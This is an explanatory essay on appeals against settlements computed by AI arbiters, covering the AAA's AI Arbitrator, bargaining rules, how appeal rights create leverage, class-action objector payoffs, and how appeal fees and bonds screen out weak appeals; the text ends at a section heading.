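# Finality and correction when parties can appeal a bargain computed by AI

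## AI arbiters, computed bargains and the errors an appeal can correct

Arbitration is a private way to settle a dispute. The parties agree to accept the decision of a neutral arbitrator, and courts will usually enforce it. An AI arbiter is an AI system that does some or all of the arbitrator's work. It computes a settlement or an award from the parties' reports, which are whatever they tell it about their preferences, costs, alternatives or evidence. It does this either alone or with a human who signs the result.

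Any arbiter makes mistakes, and the usual remedy is an appeal, a review of the ruling that one party can request without the other's consent. Appeals can correct errors, but a party that lost fairly can also use one to delay the outcome or to extract a payment for dropping it. Parties may also tell the arbiter different things at the first hearing if they know they can get a second. Designers of AI arbiters therefore have to choose how much correction to allow, at what price and until when.

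### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The best-documented working example is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US nonprofit that administers private arbitrations. The AAA launched it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without live witnesses. The launch release, the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, announced plans to add other industries, case types and higher-value claims. The AAA has since carried out part of this plan. A May 2026 law firm review, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), listed only construction disputes, but the current product page, the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, also covers two-party, documents-only commercial cases.

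The tool's rules are much more informative than its record so far. Both sides must opt in, and according to Quinn Emanuel, the tool had not yet issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because of a lack of mutual consent.

Under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a claimant pays $2,500 and files online. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process, and the AAA refunds the claimant if the respondent declines. The two sides then file written arguments and evidence in turn, ten business days apart. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster.

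The AI then summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award with brief reasons, damages and costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties don't see any of these steps, only the signed award.

It is unclear how much of the decision the human makes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) states on its product page that only the human arbitrator decides the case, but under its rules both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The AAA's October 2025 FAQ, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, says that if the AI gets a case wrong, the human must detect and correct the problem before issuing the award. That makes the human's reading of the file the main safeguard, but Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*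 (March 2026) noted that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how thorough that reading must be. In Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), arbitration lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler expect losing parties to attack awards by arguing that the human did not exercise independent judgment. Courts have begun to hear similar complaints about human arbitrators who draft with AI. Other designs, such as blockchain systems with AI validators, do not require a human signature.

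### Awards and bargains

The AI Arbitrator produces awards, which apply law to facts. For example, if the contract required a certain grade of concrete and the builder poured a cheaper one, the builder owes the difference. Competent arbitrators may disagree about such a case, but they are all looking for an answer that the contract and the law are supposed to fix in advance. There are also earlier awards to compare with. The AAA trained its system on roughly 1,400 documents-only construction cases, according to Law360.

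A computed bargain is a settlement that an AI arbiter produces from the parties' reports, either by a stated rule or by its own judgment, when neither party has wronged the other and they need to share a gain. Each party's outside option is what it would get without a settlement. The surplus is whatever cooperation yields beyond the two outside options combined, and the arbiter divides it between the parties.

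*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024), a paper on how an ideal arbitrator would choose, quotes the AAA's assurance that its arbitrators "do not split the baby" and find clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. An arbiter dividing a surplus, by contrast, almost always gives each side a share. The AI Arbitrator is therefore good evidence about procedure (who checks what, who signs, how long corrections take) but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could tell a right bargain from a wrong one.

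Suppose two firms, A and B, can carry out a project together that is worth 100. Without a deal, A would get 20 elsewhere and B would get 10. The surplus is 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. The arbiter gives each firm its outside option plus half the surplus, so A gets 20 + 35 = 55 and B gets 10 + 35 = 45.

Now suppose the arbiter puts B's outside option at 30 instead of 10. The surplus falls to 50 and each firm gains 25, so A receives 45 and B receives 55. Changing that one input moves 10 units from A to B. In general, if *a* and *b* are the outside options, A receives (100 + *a* − *b*)/2 and B receives (100 + *b* − *a*)/2, so an error in either outside option moves half the amount of the error from one firm to the other.

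Equal division of the surplus seems the natural rule here, and two standard rules in bargaining theory give the same result if both firms value money unit for unit. John Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both yield 55 and 45. A third rule, the relative utilitarian solution that Peitler defends, rescales each party's gain so that its outside option counts as 0 and its best possible outcome as 1, and then maximises the sum. In this example, every division of the surplus gives the same sum, so the rule ranks them all equally.

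The agreement is fragile. Suppose a regulation caps B's total receipts at 50, so that B can gain at most 40 while A can still gain up to 70. Nothing else changes, and the original split of 55 and 45 is still available.

| Rule | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 55 | 45 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| Relative utilitarian | 50 | 50 |

The cap doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, because it excludes only divisions that would not have been chosen anyway. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, B's share shrinks because the most B can gain has shrunk. Under the relative utilitarian rule, B's share rises to the full amount the cap allows, because one unit is now 1/40 of the most B can gain but only 1/70 of the most A can gain, so it counts for more when it goes to B. B could therefore gain or lose a good deal from the choice of rule, even when every fact in the case is agreed.

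Theory doesn't offer a neutral way to choose either. Peitler objects to the other two rules using the example of an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Both rules recommend tossing a coin. But the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty value a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes. That average cannot be higher than both outcomes, so a rational arbitrator could never strictly prefer the toss to both. Other theorists accept this reasoning but conclude that fairness requires an equal chance and that the axioms should give way. A reviewer could not settle this disagreement from the case file, even with the whole file available.

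### Four routes to the same wrong number

Suppose the parties agreed on equal division and the true outside options are 20 and 10, but the arbiter announces 45 for A and 55 for B. At least four different errors produce exactly this result, and some are much easier for a reviewer to recognise than others.

B may have falsely claimed an outside option of 30. Bargaining models usually assume that nobody can check such a claim directly. In the game used in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), for example, a buyer and a seller each have a private limit price and must infer from offers and messages whether any price would suit them both. A reviewer who sees the same file as the arbiter will recognise B's falsehood only if new evidence turns up, such as an email in which B admits that no rival client exists. B has a strong incentive to exaggerate, because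 if A reports honestly, B's share grows with its claim until the claim reaches 80. At that point B gets 80 and A gets only its outside option of 20. If B claims more than 80, the reported outside options add up to more than 100, so the arbiter finds no surplus and there is no deal.

A party may even be able to rehearse its case before arbitration. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes a companion tool from the American Arbitration Association, the Resolution Simulator, as a single-party service that returns a non-binding simulated decision. Its stated purpose is planning and settlement preparation, but a party could presumably also use a tool of this kind to learn which version of its story gets the most favorable decision.

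Alternatively, B told the truth and the arbiter misread the evidence. B's file contains a rival client's offer of 30 and, some pages later, an estimate that the rival job would cost B 20. B's outside option is therefore 10, but the arbiter missed the estimate. A reviewer can find the error by rereading the file, which takes time but no new information. The AAA's procedure has the parties check the AI's summaries partly to catch such slips early. The check works best against slips that hurt the party doing the checking. The rules require B to behave honestly, but B has no financial reason to point out a misreading that earns it 10 units. If the slip first occurs in the issue analysis or the draft award, A has no chance to see it before the award is final.

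The arbiter may also have had the right inputs and computed badly. If it swaps the two outside options when adding them to each party's half of the surplus, A gets 10 + 35 = 45 and B gets 20 + 35 = 55. When the arbiter follows a stated rule, anyone who has the rule and the inputs can redo the sum in a minute. But if it divides the surplus by its own judgment, a reviewer can do little more than form a second opinion and see how much it differs from the first.

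Finally, the arbiter may have applied a rule that one party disputes. Suppose it shared the surplus of 70 by hours worked, and B had put in 45 hours for every 25 of A's. A then gains 25 and B gains 45, which again makes 45 and 55. These firms had agreed on equal division, so a reviewer can recognise the departure. If they had not agreed on a rule, A would call the result an error, B would call equal division an error, and the reviewer would have no standard for deciding between them. Agreeing on the rule beforehand therefore greatly improves correctability, which is how readily someone can find and correct an error in a ruling.

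US arbitration practice mainly allows correction of the errors that are easiest to recognize. Under an old doctrine called *functus officio*, an arbitrator's authority ends with the final award. The New York City Bar Association (2023) found that courts applying the doctrine strictly let arbitrators fix only clerical, typographical or computational errors. It found a similar limit in arbitration institutions' own rules, even where the tribunal has overlooked a key piece of evidence. Under the AAA's rules for AI-led cases, either party may likewise ask the human arbitrator to fix a clerical, typographical or calculation error, but the arbitrator may not revisit the decision on the claim, and the rules provide no appeal on the merits.

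On those terms A could recover its 10 units if the arbiter had swapped two numbers, but not if it had overlooked the cost estimate. A could blur this distinction by describing the overlooked estimate as a failure to subtract 20 from 30. Arbitrators have stretched the category before. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Competence Corrections* (2020) describes a labour arbitrator who became convinced of an error in a final award and revised it under a rule that allowed computational corrections but barred any new decision on the merits. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit let the arbitrator decide what counted as a correction.

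### Appeal, renegotiation and finality

Parties can change a settlement by appeal or by renegotiation, which requires all of them to agree. A appeals by asking a reviewer to redo the swapped sum, and the reviewer can restore 55 and 45 even if B objects. If B would rather start work on Monday than argue, the two can instead renegotiate. B might hand back 6 units, leaving A with 51 and B with 49, and nobody would have to show that the arbiter erred. The AAA's rules allow both approaches. Before the award, the parties can jointly pause the case for up to 30 days, or longer if they agree, to try mediation. After the award, either party can request a correction without the other's consent.

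A ruling is final once no appeal can change it. Every chance to correct it delays finality, even when only narrow corrections are allowed. In AI-led cases, a party has ten business days from the award to request a correction, the other party has ten to respond, and the arbitrator then has ten to decide. The process can therefore take about six weeks, even to fix an arithmetic error. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the AAA's claim that its tool can shorten a whole case from 60–75 days to 30–45. That saving is larger than the 20–25% on the AAA's product page, which dates from testing before the launch, so neither figure deserves much weight. A contested correction could thus take as long as the case itself, and a full rehearing of the evidence would presumably take longer.

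Correcting an error may not be worth the delay. A wrong outside option moves 10 units from A to B but leaves the project worth 100, while delay can make the project worth less to both parties. If the division of the surplus were all that mattered, a long appeal over 10 units would be hard to justify to anyone but A.

There are two reasons to allow appeals. First, some errors destroy value instead of moving it between the parties. If an arbiter puts B's outside option at 85 when it is really 10, it finds no surplus, because 20 + 85 exceeds 100. The firms then fall back on their outside options of 20 and 10 and lose the 70 they could have shared. Second, a party that expects its exaggerations to stand has more reason to exaggerate, which makes such breakdowns more likely. How much an appeal helps with either problem depends on whether the reviewer can recognise the error. False reports are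 the errors that parties have most reason to produce, and they are also among the hardest to recognise.

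## How the right to appeal becomes bargaining power

An appeal can change a settlement before any reviewer reads it. Appeals take the other side's time and money, so that side may pay to avoid one, and the amount can have little to do with whether the ruling was wrong.

### What an appeal is worth as a threat

Suppose the arbiter in the two-firm example made no mistake this time and gave A 55 and B 45. B can appeal for a further 10 units, which would come out of A's share. Call this amount *T* and B's chance of winning it *p*. While the appeal is pending, the settlement doesn't take effect, and B keeps a machine that the settlement assigns to A. A would lose 10 from the delay and B would gain 6. Each side would also spend 2 on the appeal.

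If B appeals, it can expect to gain 10*p* + 6 − 2, or 10*p* + 4. A can expect to lose 10*p* + 10 + 2, or 10*p* + 12. B is better off dropping the appeal for any payment above 10*p* + 4, and A is better off paying anything below 10*p* + 12. Whatever B's chances are, the gap is 8, which is the amount the appeal would waste. Costs account for 4 of this, and the other 4 arises because the delay hurts A more than it helps B. If the firms split this saving equally, A pays B 10*p* + 8.

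In general,

payment = *pT* + ½(*D* + *G* + *cA* − *cB*),

where *D* is A's loss from the delay, *G* is B's gain from it, and *cA* and *cB* are the two sides' own costs.

An appeal that is certain to fail is therefore worth 8 to B, and one with a 10% chance of success is worth 9. In the first case B ends up with 53 and A with 47, even though the ruling was right. The right to appeal moves 8 units from A to B, nearly as much as the 10 units that moved when the arbiter mistakenly overstated B's outside option by 20.

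Only the term *pT* depends on the merits. It is the correction B could expect from the reviewer, and a party with a good case ought to receive something like it. The other terms reflect leverage. Raising *p* by ten percentage points is worth 1 unit to B, but so are 2 extra units of delay losses for A. The costs of the appeal cancel if they are equal, and they favour B if it can litigate more cheaply than A.

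The equal split is an assumption. If the appeal is hopeless, tougher bargaining by B could push the payment up towards 12, and tougher bargaining by A could push it down towards 4. Settlement also depends on how each firm rates B's chances. If B felt certain of winning and A thought the appeal hopeless, B would want at least 14 to drop it, A would offer at most 12, and the appeal would go ahead. On these numbers, though, that happens only when B's estimate exceeds A's by more than 80 percentage points. Most of the effect of the appeal right would therefore show up in payments, and a count of the appeals that parties pursue would miss it.

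### When the threat is credible

A has no reason to pay unless it believes B would appeal. B's threat is credible if B would gain by appealing, that is, if *pT* + *G* is greater than *cB*. In the example, B would gain even with no chance of success, because the six units from the machine exceed the two units of costs.

Suppose that a neutral party locks the machine away until the appeal is over. The delay still costs A 10 but earns B nothing, so B would lose 2 by pursuing a hopeless appeal. The formula still gives a payment of 5, but it no longer applies, because A can refuse to pay and expect B to drop the appeal. If B must make a single, irreversible decision about whether to go through with the appeal, the results are as follows.

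| B's chance of success | B's gain from delay | B's net gain from appealing | A's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 10% | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 8 |

When the machine is locked away, B's threat to appeal becomes credible once its chance of winning passes 20%. The payment then jumps from zero to about 7, of which only 2 is expected correction. B can therefore collect the full leverage with a case that is barely worth arguing.

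A threat to appeal can be credible even when the case is so weak that the appeal as a whole would lose money. Lopatka and Smith give two reasons for this in *Class Action Professional Objectors* (2012). One, which they take from the legal economist Lucian Bebchuk, is that an appellant spends most of its money early, on the written brief. Suppose B has a 10% chance of winning, which gives an expected return of 1 unit, and the appeal costs 2 units, of which the brief takes 1.5. Once B has filed the brief, continuing costs only 0.5, so B will continue. A still faces most of the delay at that stage, so it will pay to end the appeal. The prospect of that payment makes the brief worth filing, and because A can foresee this, B's threat is credible from the start.

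This reasoning requires at least a small chance that the appeal will succeed, but Lopatka and Smith's other reason, reputation, applies even when there is none. If B faces many opponents over the years, it can fight one hopeless appeal at a loss of 2 and then collect 5 from each later opponent that believes it would do so again. The same could happen between two firms that repeatedly bring disputes to the same AI arbiter. But reputation can also help the party under threat. If A expects many such demands, it has a reason to refuse the first few and become known for never paying.

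### Better terms, a side payment or the delay itself

B may use the threat of an appeal to renegotiate the terms. In the example, B gives up its appeal in exchange for changing the division from 55 and 45 to 47 and 53. Both firms agree to the change, so it counts as renegotiation, although A agrees only because refusing would cost it more.

The appellant may instead hold out, leaving the terms alone and asking for money to let them take effect. Between two parties, this has the same result as renegotiation, since every unit that B receives comes from A. With more parties, the results differ. An appellant might complain that a settlement shortchanges a thousand people, then accept a private payment to drop the complaint, leaving the other 999 no better off.

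A party may also want the delay for its own sake. If the machine earned B 15 during the appeal instead of 6, a hopeless appeal would bring B 13 and cost A only 12. B would want at least 13 to drop the appeal and A would pay at most 12, so B would appeal and see it through. A ban on side payments would not discourage such an appeal, but a limit on how long B can keep the machine would.

### Objectors to class-action settlements

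Most of the evidence on holding out comes from US class actions. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, often a very large group with small claims. Their lawyers (class counsel) negotiate a settlement with the defendant. The settlement binds every member who has not opted out, if a judge finds it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Members who dislike it can object, and since the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Devlin v. Scardelletti*, an objector who loses can appeal.

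One appeal can delay payment to everybody, even if no court orders a stay, because settlement contracts usually provide that nobody is paid until all appeals are over. For example, a judge approved a $425 million settlement between the bank Capital One and its savings customers on April 20, 2026. According to CBS News' *Judge approves $425 million Capital One settlement. Here's what customers should know*, customers could expect their money around July 21 if nobody appealed. An objector appealed, and the Star-Telegram quoted the settlement website's warning of a delay of "potentially over one year". At 5%, a year's interest on $425 million is about $21 million. Nothing suggests that this objector wants to be paid off, but a sum of that size gives the other side an obvious reason to offer money for dropping the appeal.

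Unlike B, objectors earn nothing from delay, because they don't hold the disputed money. The defendant usually keeps it, along with the interest. Objectors' threats depend instead on low costs and on reputation. Lopatka and Smith describe a small industry of "professional objectors", lawyers who file weak objections for class members in case after case and then offer to drop the appeals for a price. Because the governing standards are vague (lawyers' fees must be "reasonable", for instance), an objector can paste the same complaint about excessive fees into almost any case.

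Lopatka and Smith give an example in which class counsel are waiting for $1 million in fees. A year's delay at 5% would cost them $50,000 and defending the appeal another $10,000, so they would pay up to $60,000 to avoid it. The objector would spend $5,000 on the appeal for a 10% chance of a $100,000 fee, an expected profit of $5,000. Settling at the midpoint between $5,000 and $60,000 gives a payment of $32,500. If the objector had no chance of winning but counsel still believed the threat to appeal, the same method would give $27,500, so about 85% of the payment does not depend on the quality of the objection.

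Such deals are normally secret, but litigation exposed three of them. In *Theodore Frank v. Target Corporation*, the Seventh Circuit's opinion in the case better known as *Pearson v. Target*, Judge Hamilton (2020) describes a $7.5 million settlement over the marketing of dietary supplements. Three class members each filed a four-page objection, appealed after a judge approved the settlement, and dropped the appeal before filing a brief. Another class member, Theodore Frank, suspected a payoff and asked the court to investigate. Two of the objectors, Randy Nunez and Steven Buckley, turned out to have received $60,000 each, and the third, Patrick Sweeney, $10,000. The rest of the class got nothing from these deals.

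The prices fit the theory. Nunez had objected to the whole settlement, while Buckley had objected only to $975,000 of class counsel's fees. The amounts in dispute differed by a factor of nearly eight, yet each objection sold for $60,000. The defendants supplied most of the money, even though Buckley's objection could not have cost them anything, because the fees came out of a fixed fund. Hamilton concluded that they were paying to end the case. Three payments in one case can't establish a general pattern, however, and Nunez maintained that part of the money was for dropping a separate lawsuit, which the court considered worthless by then.

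The trial judge had let the objectors keep the money, reasoning that they had broken no law and had taken nothing from the class. The Seventh Circuit reversed in August 2020 and held that they must give up all $130,000. In its view, the objectors had sold something they didn't own, whether or not their objections had merit. If the objections had merit, the objectors had sold a chance of improvement that belonged to the whole class. If not, they had been paid only because the class's lawsuit was valuable enough for others to want it settled. The court relied on *Young v. Higbee Co.*, a 1945 Supreme Court case in which two shareholders challenged a bankruptcy plan on behalf of a whole class of shareholders, then sold their shares and the appeal for seven times the market price of the shares.

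### What objectors add

Frank was himself an objector in the same case. The trial judge approved an earlier settlement, proposed in 2013, over Frank's objection. Frank appealed and won. The Seventh Circuit called the arrangement a "selfish deal" between class counsel and the defendants, and criticised a clause that would return any cut in the lawyers' fees to the defendants instead of giving it to the class. Under the $7.5 million settlement that replaced the earlier one, a cut in fees would benefit the class. Frank received $180,000 in legal fees for the improvement, openly and with the court's approval.

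This kind of correction matters because neither side has any reason to point out what is wrong with a deal once they have settled. Lewis, Johnstone and colleagues (2026) find in *Settlement Scrutiny in the Wake of 2018 Amendments to Rule 23(e)* that appeals courts have become more willing to overturn approved settlements. In *Drazen v. Pinto*, a 2024 case about marketing calls and texts, only 24,059 of some 1.24 million class members had claimed anything, but the trial judge had based the lawyers' fees on what the whole class could have received. The appeals court threw out both the settlement and the fees.

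Objectors can have mixed motives even when they are right. In 2026 another appeals court ruled that a judge should not have certified the class behind a $147.5 million insurance settlement. The winning objectors, according to Law360's *Objectors Sink $148M Lincoln National Class Deal At 2nd Circ*, were pursuing parallel cases in other states. They presumably wanted to protect those cases, but that doesn't make the ruling wrong. Appeals like theirs would be hard to sort by motive, and judges are reluctant to try. Lopatka and Smith note that courts readily call someone a professional objector but rarely impose penalties for it. They add that an objector who takes a payment usually withdraws the appeal before any judge reviews it.

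### Court approval of side payments

Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposed instead that objectors be barred from accepting anything of value for dropping an appeal. Objectors who wanted only a payoff would then have no reason to appeal. The ban would take little from those who wanted a better settlement, since a court can still pay them for any improvement they achieve.

Lopatka and Smith objected that the parties could make their deal before the objector filed the appeal. Rule 23(e)(5)(B), a milder rule that took effect in December 2018, closes this gap, at least on paper. As set out in NCLC's *FRCP 23 2018 Amendments Redline* (2019), it covers payments for "forgoing" an objection or an appeal as well as for withdrawing one, and allows them only if the trial court approves after a hearing. An earlier rule had required approval for withdrawing objections in the trial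 court but not on appeal, so objectors waited until the appeal to seek payment.

A court can review only the deals it knows about. Guidelines posted by GW Law therefore recommend that judges ask class counsel about any contact with people who decided not to object.

The evidence on whether the rule worked is thin. *Objector Blackmail Update* (Fitzpatrick 2020) found six requests for approval up to April 2020, of which judges granted four. In two of the approvals, the judge cited the benefit of avoiding further delay, which is a poor reason, since the objector had caused the delay by appealing. Two courts accepted that the objection had helped to frame the issues, which a court could say of almost any objection. In a case about defective airbags, the objectors had at least suggested a lottery to encourage more people to file claims, and class counsel adopted it. A judge who refused to approve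 a $300,000 payment wrote that approving it would only encourage others to demand the same.

The approved payments may have been smaller than the old secret ones. In the three approved cases where the amount was public, Fitzpatrick found that it closely followed the value of the objectors' lawyers' hours, plus expenses and small sums for the objectors themselves. The payments were larger where class counsel's fees were larger, but he concluded that they did not appear to depend on those fees. If payment for time and expenses became the norm, the leverage term in the formula would largely disappear, because an objector would recover little more than its costs, and only if the judge agreed.

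Fitzpatrick also looked for a drop in appeals and found none. Parties appealed in 107 settled class actions that ended in 2018 and in 120 that ended in 2019, even though the number of settled cases fell from 2,809 to 2,691. He calls the measure crude, and it could easily have missed a real effect. It includes appeals by anyone, and his earlier research had found only 27 appeals by objectors in a year. If the rule had stopped half of those, the total would have fallen by about 13, which ordinary variation could hide. The measure also misses deals made before anyone appeals. Six requests in sixteen months could mean that fewer objectors were selling their appeals, or that some were selling them without asking the court.

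Fitzpatrick remains sceptical of the rule and suggests that the parties could protect themselves with a clause making the settlement void if the defendant or class counsel ever paid an objector. Objectors would then know that they would not be paid. He had never seen anyone try it. The clause works only if the parties would really let the settlement collapse, which could cost them much more than a payoff.

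### Larger bonds

Lopatka and Smith propose using appeal bonds. Courts could already require objectors to post them, but some appeals courts limited the amount to minor costs such as filing and transcript fees. Under their proposal, an objector would have to post the full cost of the appeal in advance, including lawyers' fees and the interest lost through delay, and would owe that amount to everyone else if the appeal failed. The appeals court could not hear anything from the objector, including a complaint that the bond was too high, until the bond was posted. An objector who withdrew partway through would pay for the delay up to that point.

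The bond raises the objector's costs and removes the other side's reason to pay. In the example with $60,000 at stake, class counsel facing a hopeless appeal would recover the whole sum from the bond. They would gain nothing by paying the objector to drop the appeal, even if the objector had a reputation for carrying out threats. If the appeal has some chance of success, counsel still face some risk, so the objector keeps some leverage, though less than without the bond.

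The main danger is that the bond also stops good appeals. The trial judge could reduce it, but only for an objector who has a legitimate case and can't afford the full amount, and that judge would be assessing a challenge to their own ruling. Lopatka and Smith accept that the proposal would block some sound appeals but expect it to block few, partly because Smith, a federal appeals judge, has found trial judges to be generally conscientious. They base this expectation on informed opinion rather than data. Fitzpatrick thinks that bonds do more harm than good because they discourage legitimate objectors. The 2018 amendments did not include bonds, although the legal blog post *Class Action* notes that some commentators had asked for a security requirement.

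Some settlements instead pay class counsel as soon as the trial judge approves the deal, and counsel must refund the money if an appeal succeeds. This removes most of what counsel lose from delay, so they would pay an objector much less to drop the appeal. Lopatka and Smith point out that the defendant gives up the use of the money during the appeal and will want a discount in return. Class members still have to wait, so counsel who care about them may still be willing to pay the objector.

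### When any one of many parties can appeal

Suppose an AI arbiter settles a project among eleven firms and one of them threatens a hopeless appeal. As in the two-firm case, it would gain 4 by appealing. But the delay would now cost each of the other ten firms 10, and they would spend 2 on a joint defence, for a total loss of 102. If the appellant and the other ten as a group split the net saving from avoiding the appeal equally, the appellant would get 53, compared with 8 in the two-firm case. Its leverage grows with the number of firms kept waiting, even though its case is no stronger.

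However, the other ten would have to raise the money, and each would prefer the rest to pay. Class actions avoid this problem because class counsel and the defendant each have enough at stake to pay alone. A group of firms might fail to agree on contributions, which would protect them from hold-outs but leave them with the delay.

The problem is worse when several parties can appeal. Suppose A faces two parties that would each gain 4 by appealing, and that fighting both appeals together would cost A the same 12 as fighting one. A could settle by paying each of them 5, and would save 2. But once the first has taken its 5, the second is the only appellant left and can bargain for 8. A would then pay 13 in total, more than it would lose by fighting. Each appellant therefore wants to settle last, and A, expecting this, may refuse to pay even the first. Lopatka and Smith expect the same among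 objectors who act separately, so that the total payment may rise or the attempt to settle with them may fail.

A genuine correction is also worth more when there are more parties. If the arbiter has used the wrong figure for a shared cost, one firm's successful appeal may help all eleven, but a private payment to that firm to drop the appeal leaves the other ten with the error. This is the argument for letting every party see and approve any such payment, much as the 2018 rule has a judge do.

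A blunter approach is to restrict who may appeal. Lopatka and Smith considered allowing only the named plaintiffs to appeal a class settlement. They concluded that this would nearly eliminate professional objectors, but that no higher court would review a bad deal once the lawyers and the trial judge had accepted it. The eleven firms could choose a milder restriction and require three of them to join any appeal. No single firm could then hold up the project, but if the arbiter wronged only one firm, that firm would need to find two others willing to wait for the appeal.

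## What appeal fees and bonds deter, and whom

Requiring three firms to join an appeal stops sound appeals as well as hopeless ones. A price can be more selective, because a party with a strong case expects more from an appeal and will pay more to bring it. An appeal fee is money the appellant never gets back. An appeal bond is money or a guarantee that the appellant puts up and may lose, in whole or in part, if the appeal fails.

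### What the loser knows

The case for pricing appeals starts from the fact that losing parties often know which rulings are wrong, which is information the arbiter lacks. For instance, a firm whose cost estimate the arbiter overlooked knows that the estimate was in the file. Shavell (1995) argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals let society use this knowledge to correct errors cheaply, because reviewers hear only the cases that losers bring.

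A competent reviewer reverses wrong rulings more often than right ones, so an appeal is worth more to a loser whose ruling was wrong than to one whose ruling was right. If the cost of appealing lies between those two values, only wrongly decided losers appeal. The tribunal can bring the cost into that range by charging a fee if every loser would otherwise appeal, or by paying part of the cost if even wrongly decided losers would not. Making the first hearing more accurate instead adds expense to every case, including the many that the arbiter would have decided correctly anyway.

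An appeal is worth having only if the expected correction is worth more than the review costs. Suppose the arbiter wrongly finds no surplus and two firms lose the 70 they could have shared. A reviewer who corrects such errors 70% of the time saves 49 on average, so any review that costs less than 49 is worthwhile. The saving is harder to state when an error only moves money from one firm to the other.

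Shavell's premise fits some errors better than others. A can tell when the arbiter has swapped two numbers or missed a page of A's own evidence, but not whether B invented a rival client. A may therefore appeal on suspicion, or accept a ruling based on a lie.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell's model lets losers decide whether to appeal but takes the flow of cases into the first tribunal as given, even though people also decide whether to bring a case. If a more accurate first hearing discouraged bad claims, the tribunal would hear fewer cases, and the savings would offset part of the cost of the extra accuracy. Shavell would then have overestimated the advantage of appeals.

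Schwartz's other objection is that a clever reviewer would destroy the separation. If only wronged losers appeal, the reviewer can infer from the appeal itself that the ruling was wrong, and reverse it without reading the file. Every loser would then appeal. In *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), Shavell answered that judges don't decide cases this way. The civil procedure teachers he asked thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as evidence of error, and perhaps a ground for reversal. Schwartz had anticipated this answer and thought it inadequate, because a rule that judges must ignore what they know gives them no reason to obey it. An AI reviewer might be easier to keep from drawing the inference, because its operator could mix appealed rulings with unchallenged ones and not tell it which were which.

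Shavell also replied that even if only deserving claimants came forward, the first tribunal could still get the amount wrong. Parties to a computed bargain usually dispute only the amount.

### The screening condition

As before, *p* is the appellant's chance of winning, *T* the amount it would win and *G* its gain from delay. Let *F* be the appeal fee and *K* the bond, all of which the appellant loses if the appeal fails. The appellant's own costs work exactly like a fee, so *F* can include them. A party gains by appealing if

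*pT* + *G* > *F* + (1 − *p*)*K*.

Suppose *T* = 10, a wronged party has a 70% chance of winning an appeal, and a fairly treated party has a 10% chance. If neither gains from delay, the wronged party expects to gain 7 from an appeal and the fairly treated party expects to gain 1. Any fee between 1 and 7 therefore deters only the fairly treated party.

With a bond of *K* instead of a fee, the wronged party expects to lose 0.3*K*, so it will appeal if *K* is below 7/0.3, or about 23. The fairly treated party expects to lose 0.9*K* and won't appeal if *K* is above 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If delay is worth 6 to whoever appeals, the wronged party expects to gain 13 and the fairly treated party 7 before paying anything, and both ranges move up.

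| | Fees that separate the parties | Bonds that separate the parties |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from delay | 1 to 7 | 1.1 to 23 |
| Gain from delay of 6 | 7 to 13 | 7.8 to 43 |

A workable bond is easier to set than a workable fee because the bond's expected cost depends on the merits of the appeal. A fee of 5 costs each party 5, while a bond of 5 costs the wronged party 1.5 on average and the fairly treated party 4.5. If parties gain nothing from delay, the highest fee that works is 7 times the lowest, and the highest bond that works is 21 times the lowest. A designer who must guess the stakes and the reviewer's accuracy is therefore much more likely to choose a bond that works than a fee that works. The reviewer's accuracy still affects the range of workable bonds. If wronged parties won only half their appeals, the upper limit would fall from 23 to 10.

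One flat amount can't serve disputes of very different sizes. A fee of 5 works when 10 units are at stake. But a wronged party seeking 5 expects to win only 3.5 on average and gives up, while a fairly treated party seeking 100 expects to win 10 and appeals. If neither party gains from delay, the fee has to be between 10% and 70% of the stake, so no single fee can cover stakes that differ by more than a factor of 7. For a bond, the limit is a factor of 21.

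Charging a percentage of the amount claimed solves this problem, as long as the appellant can't recover more than it claimed. Otherwise, the appellant would understate its claim to reduce the charge. But the gain from delay doesn't necessarily grow with the amount at stake, so a percentage that discourages stalling in large disputes may be too low in small ones.

Fees and bonds also change what the other side will pay to avoid an appeal. In the earlier example, a hopeless appeal would gain B 6 from delay and cost it 2, and A paid 8 to avoid it. A filing fee of 3 leaves B with a net gain of 1, so its threat remains credible, and A's payment falls by only half the fee, to 6.5. Once the fee exceeds 4, appealing would leave B worse off, so its threat is no longer credible and A pays nothing.

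A bond of 3 that goes to A when the appeal fails lowers the payment more than a fee of 3 does. The bond makes the appeal cost B 3 more and A 3 less, so the payment falls by 3, to 5. If the tribunal kept the forfeited bond, the payment would fall by only 1.5. A designer who worries about payoffs should therefore give forfeited bonds to the winning side.

### How the threat of an appeal affects the arbiter

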